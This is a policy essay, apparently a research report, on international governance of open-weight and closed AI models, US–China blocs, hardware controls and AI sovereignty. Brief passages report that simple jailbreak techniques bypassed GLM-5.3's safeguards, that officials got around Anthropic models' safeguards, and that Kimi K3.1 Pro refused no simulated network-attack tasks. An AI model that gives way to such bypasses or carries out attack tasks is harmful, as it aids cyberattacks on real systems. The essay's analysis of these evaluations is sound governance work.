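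A company can benefit without moving, by warning a government that strict rules will help a rival country. Lancieri and colleagues believe that technology companies did this successfully in 2024, when California's governor vetoed a bill on AI safety. The industry letter contains a similar warning, that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Officials should be a little sceptical of this warning, since Lancieri and colleagues find that companies rarely relocate to escape a new law, partly because governments can extend their rules to companies that leave.

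Rivalry over AI rules can end with different local rules coexisting, governments harmonising them, companies adopting one large market's rules everywhere, or each country insisting on its own rules whatever the consequences. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because too much is at stake for governments to let a foreign power write the rules. For open models, the European, American and Chinese systems still mostly coexist, since a developer can usually satisfy all three.

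NTIA warned in 2024 of a "splinter-net" divided between countries that allow open weights and countries that ban them. A country with a ban would have to block the websites that host open models to stop its citizens from downloading those published elsewhere. NTIA also thought that restrictive countries might gain influence over international standards, because their regulations would create demand for such standards.

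The division now taking shape is mainly about where a model comes from. Cheung and Wang write that by July discussion in Washington had shifted towards banning open models by country of origin and requiring labels that state the country. A general ban would face the difficulty NTIA described, since the weights would remain on public websites. Officials would also have to identify the original model as well as the publisher, because anyone can fine-tune a Chinese model and publish the result under a new name.

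## The four combinations of governance and access

Global AI governance can be unified or fragmented, and the strongest models can be open or closed, which gives four combinations. Governance is fragmented when, for example, governments each make their own rule banning models by country of origin. Governments that made their rules together would still have to decide whether developers may publish their models. None of the four combinations exists in a pure form, but each has advocates or a government moving towards it.

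### An agency that licenses closed models

Under unified governance with closed models, an international agency would decide who may offer the most capable models, and developers would keep the weights private. The best-known version is the 2023 proposal from OpenAI's founders. Gomes describes a later proposal by Robinson, in which the UN would convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency and the United States and China would negotiate its first form by 2028. Supporters want an agency because it could stop a dangerous model before release, while it can still be stopped.

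Under one possible licensing scheme, a developer planning a training run above an agreed amount of computing would declare it in advance. It would test the finished model for dangerous abilities and show inspectors that thieves could not easily copy the weights. The agency would then license the model for use through an API, on conditions such as checking customers' identities, and could suspend the licence if the developer broke those conditions.

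The nearest existing example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it doesn't license anything. National regulators license reactors. The IAEA's inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material, check them with seals and cameras, and visit on a schedule that depends on the type of plant and how much material it handles. They can call for a special inspection if their information is inadequate. When a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but other states have to impose any penalty. An AI agency that could refuse a licence would therefore need more power than the IAEA has. Within AI, the EU comes closest, because one office supervises the largest models on sale in 27 countries, but the EU issues no licences and lets developers publish their models.

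The nuclear system also rests on a bargain. Most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the states that had them promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. Under an AI version, most countries would give up building frontier models in exchange for reliable access to models built by others. After Washington cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a government could reasonably doubt that its access would be reliable.

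Licensing would do more against misuse than any alternative, because someone could monitor every user of the strongest models. It would also concentrate power, since licensed companies would be safe from new competitors and the states that controlled the licensing agency could deny access to other states. Gomes relays a warning that the industry might capture the agency, which is a real danger when most people who understand frontier models work for the companies it would inspect.

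The most likely failure, though, is that a state with a capable developer stays out of the agency. The agency would then restrain its members while that developer published its models, and the members would have less and less reason to remain.

### Common rules for open models

States could also agree on rules that permit publication. They might adopt a common release standard, with the same tests and waiting period everywhere, or pay jointly for a public model and give it away. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thinks the clearest case for open models is that they could keep power from concentrating and make AI a public good, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Her argument supports openness under any kind of governance, but a jointly owned model would fit the idea of a public good especially well.

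Existing examples are modest. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, as a common release standard would require, but they could not have delayed the release. K2-Horizon resembles a public model, although a single country's institute built it. Computing would be the main expense of a shared model, and Gomes cites a proposal for groups of states to build large computing centres for poorer countries.

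Gomes has the most detailed plan for combining open weights with unified control, and it puts the control in the chips. The plan relies on a design called FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use it. The checks from many chips could be combined into a statement such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computing to train", without revealing anything else about the model. A group of states could set the rules jointly and update them later. Gomes would start with three:

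- **Logging.** Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set size, which would be well below the size of a frontier run.
- **Registered copies.** The most capable models would run only on registered installations, so that nobody could make unauthorised copies.
- **Check-ins.** Chips would have to confirm regularly that they were following the rules. A chip that missed its check-in would lose some of its abilities but wouldn't shut down.

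An international body would review the records. It would look more closely if a data centre's activity didn't match what its owner had declared, or if a credible outsider reported a breach. A first violation would lead to extra monitoring, and an offender would lose its certification for a sustained one. In serious cases, member states could cut off the offender's access to computing. To prevent abuse, several parties would have to sign any order to slow down or disable chips, much as arming some nuclear weapons takes more than one person.

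The rule on registered copies conflicts with open release, because weights are published so that anyone can copy them. For the strongest models, the plan is closer to licensing individual copies than to openness. The logging rule covers only large training runs, so it would miss the far smaller fine-tuning runs that remove a model's safeguards.

The technology isn't ready either. Some processors already have secure areas that protect and verify the programs inside them, but most of these are ordinary processors rather than AI chips. In tests with DeepSeek models, graphics chips were on average about 12 times as fast. Persuading governments to buy the new chips may be harder than designing them, since even American allies may not want a chip that someone else can switch off. Gomes suggests rewarding manufacturers that build in the checks with looser export controls. That could persuade Nvidia,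 which wants to sell to more countries, but it gives a Chinese chipmaker no reason to join.

If this system worked, it would give poorer countries access to strong models and keep some protection against the largest abuses. If it failed, it would probably be because governments agreed on openness but never on limits. They already endorse open models in UN texts that don't require a model to pass any test.

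### Rival states that publish

In the fragmented and open case, each government makes its own rules and lets its companies publish their models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants the United States to develop more open models, and so do the companies that signed Microsoft's letter. Chinese diplomats make a similar argument for China's models. These advocates expect openness to bring users and influence, and they want customers to have a choice of suppliers.

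The existing market for open models is an example. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed 700 million downloads, and people have built more than 180,000 other models from them, according to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Many of the models are small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. This combination gives wider access than any other, and a ministry can keep using a model without staying on good terms with the country that made it. Power over AI is also less concentrated, though the owners of large data centres can still do much more with a free model than anyone else.

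Open release also makes it hard for a bloc to reward its members. Fortune (2026) describes WAICO as drawing on the surge in Chinese open-weight models, but a country can download those models without joining. China can still offer members training courses or help installing the models.

Misuse is the main drawback, because nobody can monitor the users or withdraw the model. Two rivals may both publish their models even if both would prefer that neither did, as in the release game. This arrangement would most likely end after a serious attack, when governments that had never agreed on a threshold would each set one hurriedly. Their rules would come too late for the model used in the attack and could easily ban harmless ones.

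### Blocs that keep their models to themselves

In the fragmented and closed case, each bloc would share its best models only with companies and governments it trusts. Hardly anyone recommends this as a world order. It results from separate decisions that each seem sensible, such as keeping a hacking tool away from a rival or keeping foreign software out of a power station. Chen Liang, a professor of strategy at Singapore Management University, expects both powers to require domestic language models in critical, commercial and telecommunications infrastructure, according to the university.

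Washington's June order against Anthropic has come closest to this so far, because it based access to a model on nationality. Washington also appears to be putting pressure on allies. A commentary in Caixin Global says it has reportedly warned the countries that signed its statement on AI-led growth that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Kazakhstan has joined both, so the warning is not yet a firm rule.

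A bloc has some advantages for its members. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trusted defenders who got early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Outsiders also benefited whenever the makers of widely used software released a fix to everyone. But outsiders could not use the model to check their own systems, and a country whose hospitals run locally written software would have gained little from fixes to other software.

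Power would be more concentrated here than under an international agency, because a few companies and their governments would control access and no common body would hear complaints. The blocs would also depend on each other's restraint without any agreement about it. If one developer published a strong model to win customers outside its bloc, restrictions everywhere else would no longer protect anyone from that model's abilities.

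### A dangerous model appears

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that turns out to give serious help with cyberattacks. The four combinations differ in who finds out and what they can do about it.

| Arrangement | Who probably learns first | Who can act before publication | What is possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified, closed | The agency, if the model is large enough to need a licence | The agency, by refusing permission | Members order their cloud companies to remove the model; copies remain |
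| Unified, open | The developer and a common testing body | The testing body, by delaying release | One warning reaches every member; copies remain |
| Fragmented, open | The developer, then whichever institute tests the model | The developer and its own government | Each government warns its own companies; copies remain |
| Fragmented, closed | The developer and its bloc | The bloc's leading government | Members share warnings; outsiders may hear nothing; copies remain |

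The combination of fragmented governance and open models has already had a real-world test. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and published its scores on two hacking tests, so the model's strength was public from the first day. The company presented it as a tool for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model once the weights were public.

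Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, then released them under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The two-week delay puts the release at about the end of August. EconoTimes dated it to October, which seems too late, since the US government was already describing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model in September.

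For those two weeks, Z.ai or the Chinese government could have stopped the release. CAISI, the American testing centre, did not publish its assessment until 17 September, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. It judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so that comparison deserves some caution, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 dangerous.

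The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI safety institute published its own study on 30 October, eleven weeks after the announcement. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Four organisations in three countries had examined the same model, and none of their findings could affect its release. The repetition had some value, because a Japanese bank that distrusts both Anthropic and the American government could rely on its own country's institute.

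A common release standard would have improved this mainly by moving the tests to before release. CAISI records Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 as released on 16 June and took until 8 July, 22 days later, to assess it. At that pace, a two-week wait before release is too short, but a month would be enough. The institutes tested K3 in less than 11 days, but called the results preliminary. With a month, a testing body could have warned software companies what was coming and asked Z.ai for a longer delay if those companies needed one.

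Tests will miss some abilities, so a unified system would still need a way to warn its members when these are discovered later. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, support emergency response teams for AI, modelled on those that help organisations during cyberattacks. Such a team could alert every member within hours, but it could not recall an open model, and hardware checks would probably not find the people running it. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of K3's total. At one byte per parameter, it fits on one server with eight data-centre chips, so an attacker's use would look like ordinary business use.

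A licensing agency would face this problem only if something had already gone wrong. The developer might be in a country that never joined, or might have used distillation to get the ability from a training run too small to need a licence. The agency could order hosting companies to remove the model within days and lower its threshold for the next one. It would have far more control if the same ability appeared in a closed model it had licensed, because the developer could stop customers from using that ability, which no publisher of open weights could do. In December, for example, Anthropic announced that it would stop every customer from using Claude for codebreaking research, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

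Closed blocs could act just as quickly on their own models. But if one bloc discovered the danger, its intelligence services might prefer to exploit it before telling anyone else. Countries outside the blocs would learn of the danger from the attacks, and they would have no strong model to investigate with unless they had downloaded the dangerous one.

Whether a model is open or closed determines what anyone can do after its release. Unified governance matters most in the weeks before release. Some of its benefit is still possible under fragmented governance if developers wait for tests before releasing their models, as Z.ai and Moonshot both did, but that depends on the developers' goodwill.

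### Closed today and open in five months

The scheme classifies models as either open or closed, but in practice openness varies with a model's capability and over time. In October 2026, the top eight models on one widely used ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis were all closed.

Moonshot's releases show how quickly open models can gain an ability that only closed models had. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in the July tests, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, in simulated attacks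 on company networks.

The institute used three new simulations with stronger security than before. On a small company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the most difficult simulation, which two newer OpenAI models had completed. Ten attempts are too few to show that Kimi is better, and the networks had no human defenders. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

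Roughly on schedule, an open model has now made the same large advance that closed models made in the spring. Mythos 5 was new in June, and by November, five months later, anyone could download a model equal to it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

This makes it hard to say what "closed" governance should cover. Hacker and colleagues argued in December 2024 that models above certain capability thresholds might have to become more closed, with special access for researchers. A government could define that threshold relative to the frontier, for example by forbidding developers to publish any model less than six months behind the best one. Every ability would still become public later, but defenders would know how long they had. Alternatively, the government could name an ability, such as breaking into a defended network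 unaided, and forbid publication of any model that has it.

A fixed threshold gives lasting protection, but it gets harder to maintain as training costs fall and more companies learn to reach the forbidden ability. An agency that starts with five developers to inspect might later have fifty. The moving threshold needs much less enforcement and would be easier for China to accept, since its companies are already behind. It is a poor choice for any ability that defenders can't prepare for in six months, but it seems better than a fixed threshold for software flaws, where fixes are possible.

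### Chips that divide and models that spread

The degree of unity also varies, because governments can divide some parts of AI more easily than others. The commentary in Caixin Global argues that governments can split chips, but not models, between an American and a Chinese bloc. Only a few companies make advanced chips and the machines that print them, so officials can count shipments and stop them. Published weights are already in use all over the world, so a government would have to police every developer and business to restrict them, and distillation leaves almost no trace. The commentary predicts that hardware will be divided while the supply of models stays shared. It calls this the worst of both, since everyone pays for duplicate chip industries without getting the security they wanted.

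*Chips, Code, and Control*, from the Stockholm research institute ISDP, makes the same distinction between hardware and algorithms and says that states are wrong to treat them as one contest. The history of older technologies gives this view some support. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed because people could copy the code, while export controls on physical equipment have worked reasonably well. Gomes uses the same history to argue for building controls into chips.

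The argument is right about the spread of model files but less convincing about their use. A government can't keep a Chinese model out of its country, but it can forbid ministries, banks and power companies from running one, and large organisations mostly obey. If both powers required domestic models in critical infrastructure, as Chen expects, the market for models would split, even though anyone could still download the weights and attackers would ignore the rule.

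Hardware and models are also more closely linked than the argument suggests. According to the Asia Society, most Chinese models run on Nvidia chips today, though developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu have begun tuning theirs for Chinese chips. These models would still run on other chips after some engineering work, so the split in chips would make it harder for models to cross borders but wouldn't stop them. Chip controls can also slow the training of the next open model. This delay is a security benefit, so "the worst of both" is too harsh. The benefit could disappear, however, if China learns to make the most advanced chip-printing machines itself.

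There may also be a division by purpose, between commercial AI and strategic systems. *High vs. Low AGI* compares cooperation on commercial AI with the gas trade between Russia and the EU, which continued through serious political conflict without making the two sides trust each other. The comparison suggests that a common test for commercial models is possible without a wider settlement, but would not lead to one.

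### Which description fits December 2026

As of December 2026, AI rules are fragmented. No agency licenses frontier models, no shared standard governs their release, and chips with built-in checks are still a proposal. Voluntary testing among allies comes closest to unity, but while Britain and the United States tested K3 together, several organisations examined GLM-5.3 separately.

Access to an AI ability depends on how long ago it first appeared. At the frontier, American companies choose their users and the US government has shown that it can exclude foreigners, so the newest abilities are close to the fragmented and closed case. About five months later, the same abilities are close to the fragmented and open case, mainly because Chinese developers release open models. "Fragmented, with a closed frontier and open models close behind" therefore describes the situation better than any one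 of the four combinations.

That description could quickly become outdated, because it depends on a few decisions in two countries. If Beijing adopted its draft export controls and then stopped granting automatic licences, the supply of strong open models would shrink within months, and the world would move towards closed blocs without any negotiation. If an American company openly released a frontier model, the delay that defenders now rely on would disappear for all of that model's capabilities.

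## Countries that depend on models built elsewhere

Most governments cannot grant or refuse a Chinese export licence or make an American company publish its weights, and no international forum has given them a vote on either. Supporters of open models argue that downloading them gives these countries an independence they have not gained through diplomacy. This goal is usually called AI sovereignty, a state's ability to run, adapt and govern the AI it relies on without another state's permission.

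The argument has three premises: these countries can't train frontier models themselves, a foreign supplier can withdraw an API, and nobody can withdraw weights that a country has already downloaded. If all three are true, a country is safer with the weights than with an API account. But it still isn't independent, because it needs other things to use the weights.

Few governments expect to make everything themselves, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that summarises a June 2026 workshop. The memo suggests that most governments want "AI agency", the ability to act on choices that suit their national interests. They are likely to combine guaranteed access to foreign models with some capacity at home in case that access fails. Open models are much better suited to this goal than to full self-sufficiency.

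### Where the computing power is

Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show roughly where they go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American lead is growing, as the United States took 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful types.

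Europe is also far behind. The Centre for Future Generations puts the EU's share at 5–6% in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*.

| What the figure measures | United States | China | European Union | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Not given | Epoch AI |
| Location of computing capacity | About 75% | Not given | 5–6% | CFG |
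| Ownership at the end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% | Not given | Epoch AI |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Other American firms, such as SpaceX, own large data centres, so some of the computing power located abroad probably also belongs to American companies. A government may count a data centre as national capacity even though a company in Seattle decides who uses it. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found similar mismatches across the industry. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these involves production in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips, but its own companies are linked to only one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a local headquarters nor a local factory is enough to give a government control.

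The premise that these countries can't train frontier models is close to true. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models. Companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch, and few governments could match even a small part of that. Many countries can still train smaller models, and some have.

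### What a download protects

In June 2026, a US government order made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed that countries can suddenly lose access to a foreign API. The government acted after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

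The models were three days old, so few foreign customers are likely to have built much on them. Still, according to the Stanford programme, governments abroad were more interested in the "kill switch" the order revealed than in the danger that prompted it. The programme held its workshop on 17 June, while the order was still in force, so participants may have seen the alarm at its height. But the order would not have affected a ministry running downloaded weights on its own machines.

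For a country that runs a model on its own machines, the hardware is the main expense. The hardware that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 costs more than two million dollars, which a finance ministry can afford but a district hospital can't. Many jobs don't need a model of that size. The Stanford memo distinguishes tasks for which "good enough" AI will do from those that require the frontier, and says many governments haven't yet worked out which of their tasks belong in each group. An older open model can translate official letters for years, but it would soon be inadequate for defending a power grid against attackers who use the newest models.

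A country that can't buy the hardware can rent it, usually from an American cloud company. That company could close the account, but the customer would keep the open model's weights and could move them to another host. This is an improvement on a closed model, which no other company can run without the developer's consent.

Chips are harder to replace. Almost all AI computing power comes from a single chip foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026). China can't yet supply an alternative at a similar scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. However, a supplier of ordinary chips can only withhold future shipments. Chips already installed keep working, so a country that has both chips and weights has time to look for other suppliers.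 It would lose that advantage if it bought a proposed type of chip that must check in regularly to stay fully functional.

Downloading a model does not remove political bias that its developer trained into it. The user can fine-tune the model against a bias, with fewer limits than most APIs impose, but has to find the bias first. Tran (2026) explains in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that reading the weights is not enough, because even full access may not show what caused an answer, and different methods of explaining the same answer can contradict each other. Officials therefore have to test the model by asking it questions, whether it is Chinese or American, and they will find only the biases they think to test for. A team in Kampala, for example, would probably check what a Chinese model says about Ugandan politics before checking what it says about Taiwan.

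### What developers and governments have chosen

Many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models, according to Munga's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Carnegie Endowment, November 2026). Munga attributes this to cost, access and the freedom to adapt a model, and warns against reading it as support for China. On Hugging Face, models derived from Alibaba's Qwen outnumber those derived from Google's models by nearly two to one.

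Munga's best example is Sunflower, a language model for Uganda. Its developer built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run, and fit on a phone. They can learn speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read easily. The developer moved from a Chinese supplier to an American one without needing either government's permission, which is the kind of agency the Stanford workshop meant. However, one project can't show how easily others could switch, and developers can switch only while several companies publish suitable models.

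Governments' own projects depend less on China than the figures from Hugging Face suggest. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, analyses an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are developing language models. Forty of these disclose how they build their models. Seventeen train from scratch, 19 adapt an existing open model, and four do both. The 23 projects that adapt models named 36 base models between them, counting repeats:

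| Base model | Developer | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral | 7 |
| Gemma | Google | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI | 3 |

American companies supplied nearly two-thirds. The index counts projects up to January 2026, but government projects can take a long time to plan, so it probably reflects somewhat older preferences. The Hugging Face count is more recent but gives a hobbyist's experiment as much weight as a national programme. Both sources point to growth in the use of Chinese models. Only one project in the index used Qwen before 2025, but four more did in 2025, one in each quarter. Two were in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates. Chavez estimates that, at that rate, Chinese models could provide the base for about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027.

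The projects' greatest weakness is their reliance on developers continuing to release open models. Meta said that its Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach. If both stopped releasing open models, governments would lose updates from the most popular supplier and from the one that grew fastest in 2025. They could keep using the old weights, but a country that adopted today's best open model would go from about five months behind the closed frontier to about 17 months behind after a year without a new release.

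National projects could replace some of that supply. Of the 50 language-model projects, 43 have published weights in some form or announced that they will. Japan, India, Germany and South Korea are training models from scratch, aiming to reach the frontier. They may not reach it, but smaller countries could still adapt any weights they publish.

### The letter about choosing sides

Washington has considered making its partners choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. On 14 August 2026, Reuters described a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, the June declaration in favour of AI-led growth (AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). The signatories included members of Pax Silica and other governments that wanted to work with Washington on AI.

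The officials called signing the Pax Silica declaration a commitment, urged governments to "choose deliberately", and ruled out membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They didn't name China or WAICO in that passage, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". Reuters reported that the letter would warn governments that they would be excluded from the American coalition if they also joined the Chinese one.

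Reuters did not establish that anyone had sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't determine when the department meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents".

Some headlines implied that the US had already sent the letter. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) appeared under the headline "US tells 35 countries to pick a side on AI", though the story was about a draft. *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, described a letter that Washington was "set to send". On 17 August, *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) described the letter as unsent. Four days later, *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), in The Times of Central Asia, noted that the text could still change and that the department hadn't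 publicly adopted its position.

The best-supported account is therefore that the State Department drafted an ultimatum and somebody leaked it. The department may have sent it later or given partners the same message privately, but none of these reports shows that it did. The later commentary in Caixin Global said Washington had reportedly warned its partners, which is a stronger claim than the Reuters story supports. The leak may have had some effect anyway, since every government on the list could read about the threat.

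The passages Reuters quoted concern membership of organisations. They would not stop a government that left WAICO from continuing to use Qwen. But Pax Silica also aims to reduce its members' reliance on adversaries for AI models, so a demand about models could follow.

### Kazakhstan, Singapore and the European Union

In August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both coalitions. The political scientist Zamir Karazhanov doubts that it will stop working with China on AI (Haidar, 2026, *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*). China borders Kazakhstan and is one of its leading trading partners. Karazhanov thinks much depends on whether the United States makes technological alignment a condition of continued partnership.

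Kazakhstan can resist some of that pressure because the United States needs its minerals. Kazakhstan produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia. Six members of the US House of Representatives met President Tokayev in Astana on 25 August, eleven days after the Reuters story, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Bipartisan U.S. Congressional Visit Highlights Expanding Partnership with Kazakhstan* (2026). Congress doesn't run Pax Silica, so the visit is weak evidence about the letter, but it shows that relations continued despite Kazakhstan's dual membership.

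Singapore has put off deciding whether to take part in WAICO. The minister Josephine Teo discussed the invitation in Parliament on 9 September. According to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026), ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional group, has no common view on WAICO or Pax Silica, so Singapore will consider the invitation alongside its wider relations with China and others. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a Chinese model, so the country has what many others want from China without having joined WAICO. It has less freedom over hardware, because exporters now need an American licence to send it advanced chips.

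The EU joined Pax Silica in June, but some of its advisers want to rely less on both the United States and China. CFG warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". That warning is fair for future models, chips and support, but it understates the difference between a supplier that can switch off a service and one that can only stop providing updates.

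CFG wants the EU to direct more of its public procurement, worth roughly €2 trillion a year, towards European developers of open models. It would start in areas where local control matters most, such as cybersecurity and public services, and would not require open models where closed ones are clearly better. It also wants funding for defences against models that Europe doesn't control, because buying European models would not protect against attackers who use Chinese or American ones.

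The plan would be expensive at first. According to CFG, Mistral, the leading European developer, trails the best American and Chinese models by 6 to 12 months and charges more per token. Europe also has fewer than 63 qualified candidates for every 100 advanced AI engineering jobs. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* makes a different argument for investment, that foreign governments will hesitate to restrict a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's computing power. This argument is plausible but doesn't establish how large the share has to be, and 5–6% may be too small. For now, Europe probably gets more influence from the size of its market than from its computing power.

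### Mediating or choosing

Tran thinks some middle powers can do better by not choosing a side. Rival states can't reliably check each other's AI systems, partly because nobody fully understands how the systems work. Trust therefore comes to depend on audits and certificates, which a country with competent institutions and good relations with both sides can provide. Tran identifies three strategies from the examples of South Korea, Singapore and India: delaying commitments, aligning with different powers on different subjects, and translating between their rules.

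Open weights make this kind of mediation easier because American researchers can repeat Singapore's tests of a Chinese model on the same weights. But neither power has to accept a mediator's findings, and Washington could object to the mediator's other ties. Tran concedes that staying out of both camps has become harder because countries now depend on the same networks of trade, technology and finance.

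The American official who spoke to Reuters doubted that a country could be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese initiative to promote another. This concern is partly justified for hardware. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern consistent with large-scale chip smuggling. But WAICO didn't exist then, and membership is a poor guide to whether a country will protect restricted chips. Washington would learn more by inspecting data centres and customs records.

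Some countries lack bargaining assets like Kazakhstan's uranium or Singapore's institutions. Countries that have them may be able to use them only once, according to the Stanford memo, because suppliers will then look elsewhere. Middle powers could pool their purchasing to create a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware. But they would first have to agree on common standards for buying AI, and the United States might offer individual countries better terms to stay out.

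Mediation therefore seems realistic for a few states, mainly in testing models and setting standards. Many others may eventually have to choose a chip supplier, because the United States can set conditions on access to its chips. They don't need to choose between American and Chinese models while both countries publish good ones.

### If Chinese developers stopped publishing

The effect of China closing its models would depend on which ones it closed. The draft controls China proposed in October would mainly affect the largest and most capable models. A project like Sunflower needs a small model it can afford to adapt, so it could probably continue with Qwen or switch to Gemma. If Alibaba also closed its smaller models to protect its revenue, the Thai and Ugandan projects would lose access to future versions, but other companies could supply a replacement.

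Countries that use open models for difficult programming or cyber defence would lose more. They need open models that stay close to the frontier, and most of the strongest ones come from China. They could switch to a less capable open model from Mistral or an American developer, or buy access to a closed model.

That would also weaken their bargaining position. When Washington cut off foreigners in June, GLM-5.2 was available the next day. If foreign customers had no comparable model to download, a similar order would hurt them more, and an American promise of reliable access would be worth more. The Stanford memo suggests that Washington could offer such a promise in return for commitments on safety and security. But it notes that many countries don't trust American assurances, and that the bargain would work best for countries with something to trade, such as India with its data or Brazil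 with its energy.

Beijing could offer access too. Its draft doesn't treat use of a model through an API as an export, so Chinese companies could close their weights and keep selling the service abroad. Countries that chose Chinese models so that the US couldn't cut off their access would then run the same risk with China. WAICO members could also get private copies through the easier export procedures that the commerce ministry has promised them, which would give Washington a stronger reason to make countries choose between the US and China.

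## What divided states can still agree about model release

The United States and China would still share some of the risks even if they made other governments choose between them. A criminal in either country could use an open model to attack hospitals in the other. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Less ambitious agreements may still be possible, and some need no world authority.

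In the Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, six research groups considered which AI issues need international rules. They looked at whether harm crosses borders, companies can gain by moving to a laxer country, weak regulators in some countries create risks for the rest, and systems have to work together internationally. They found that international rules would have the clearest benefits for overseeing companies that provide computing power, tracing where content comes from, evaluating models, monitoring incidents and managing risks. The benefits seemed lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias.

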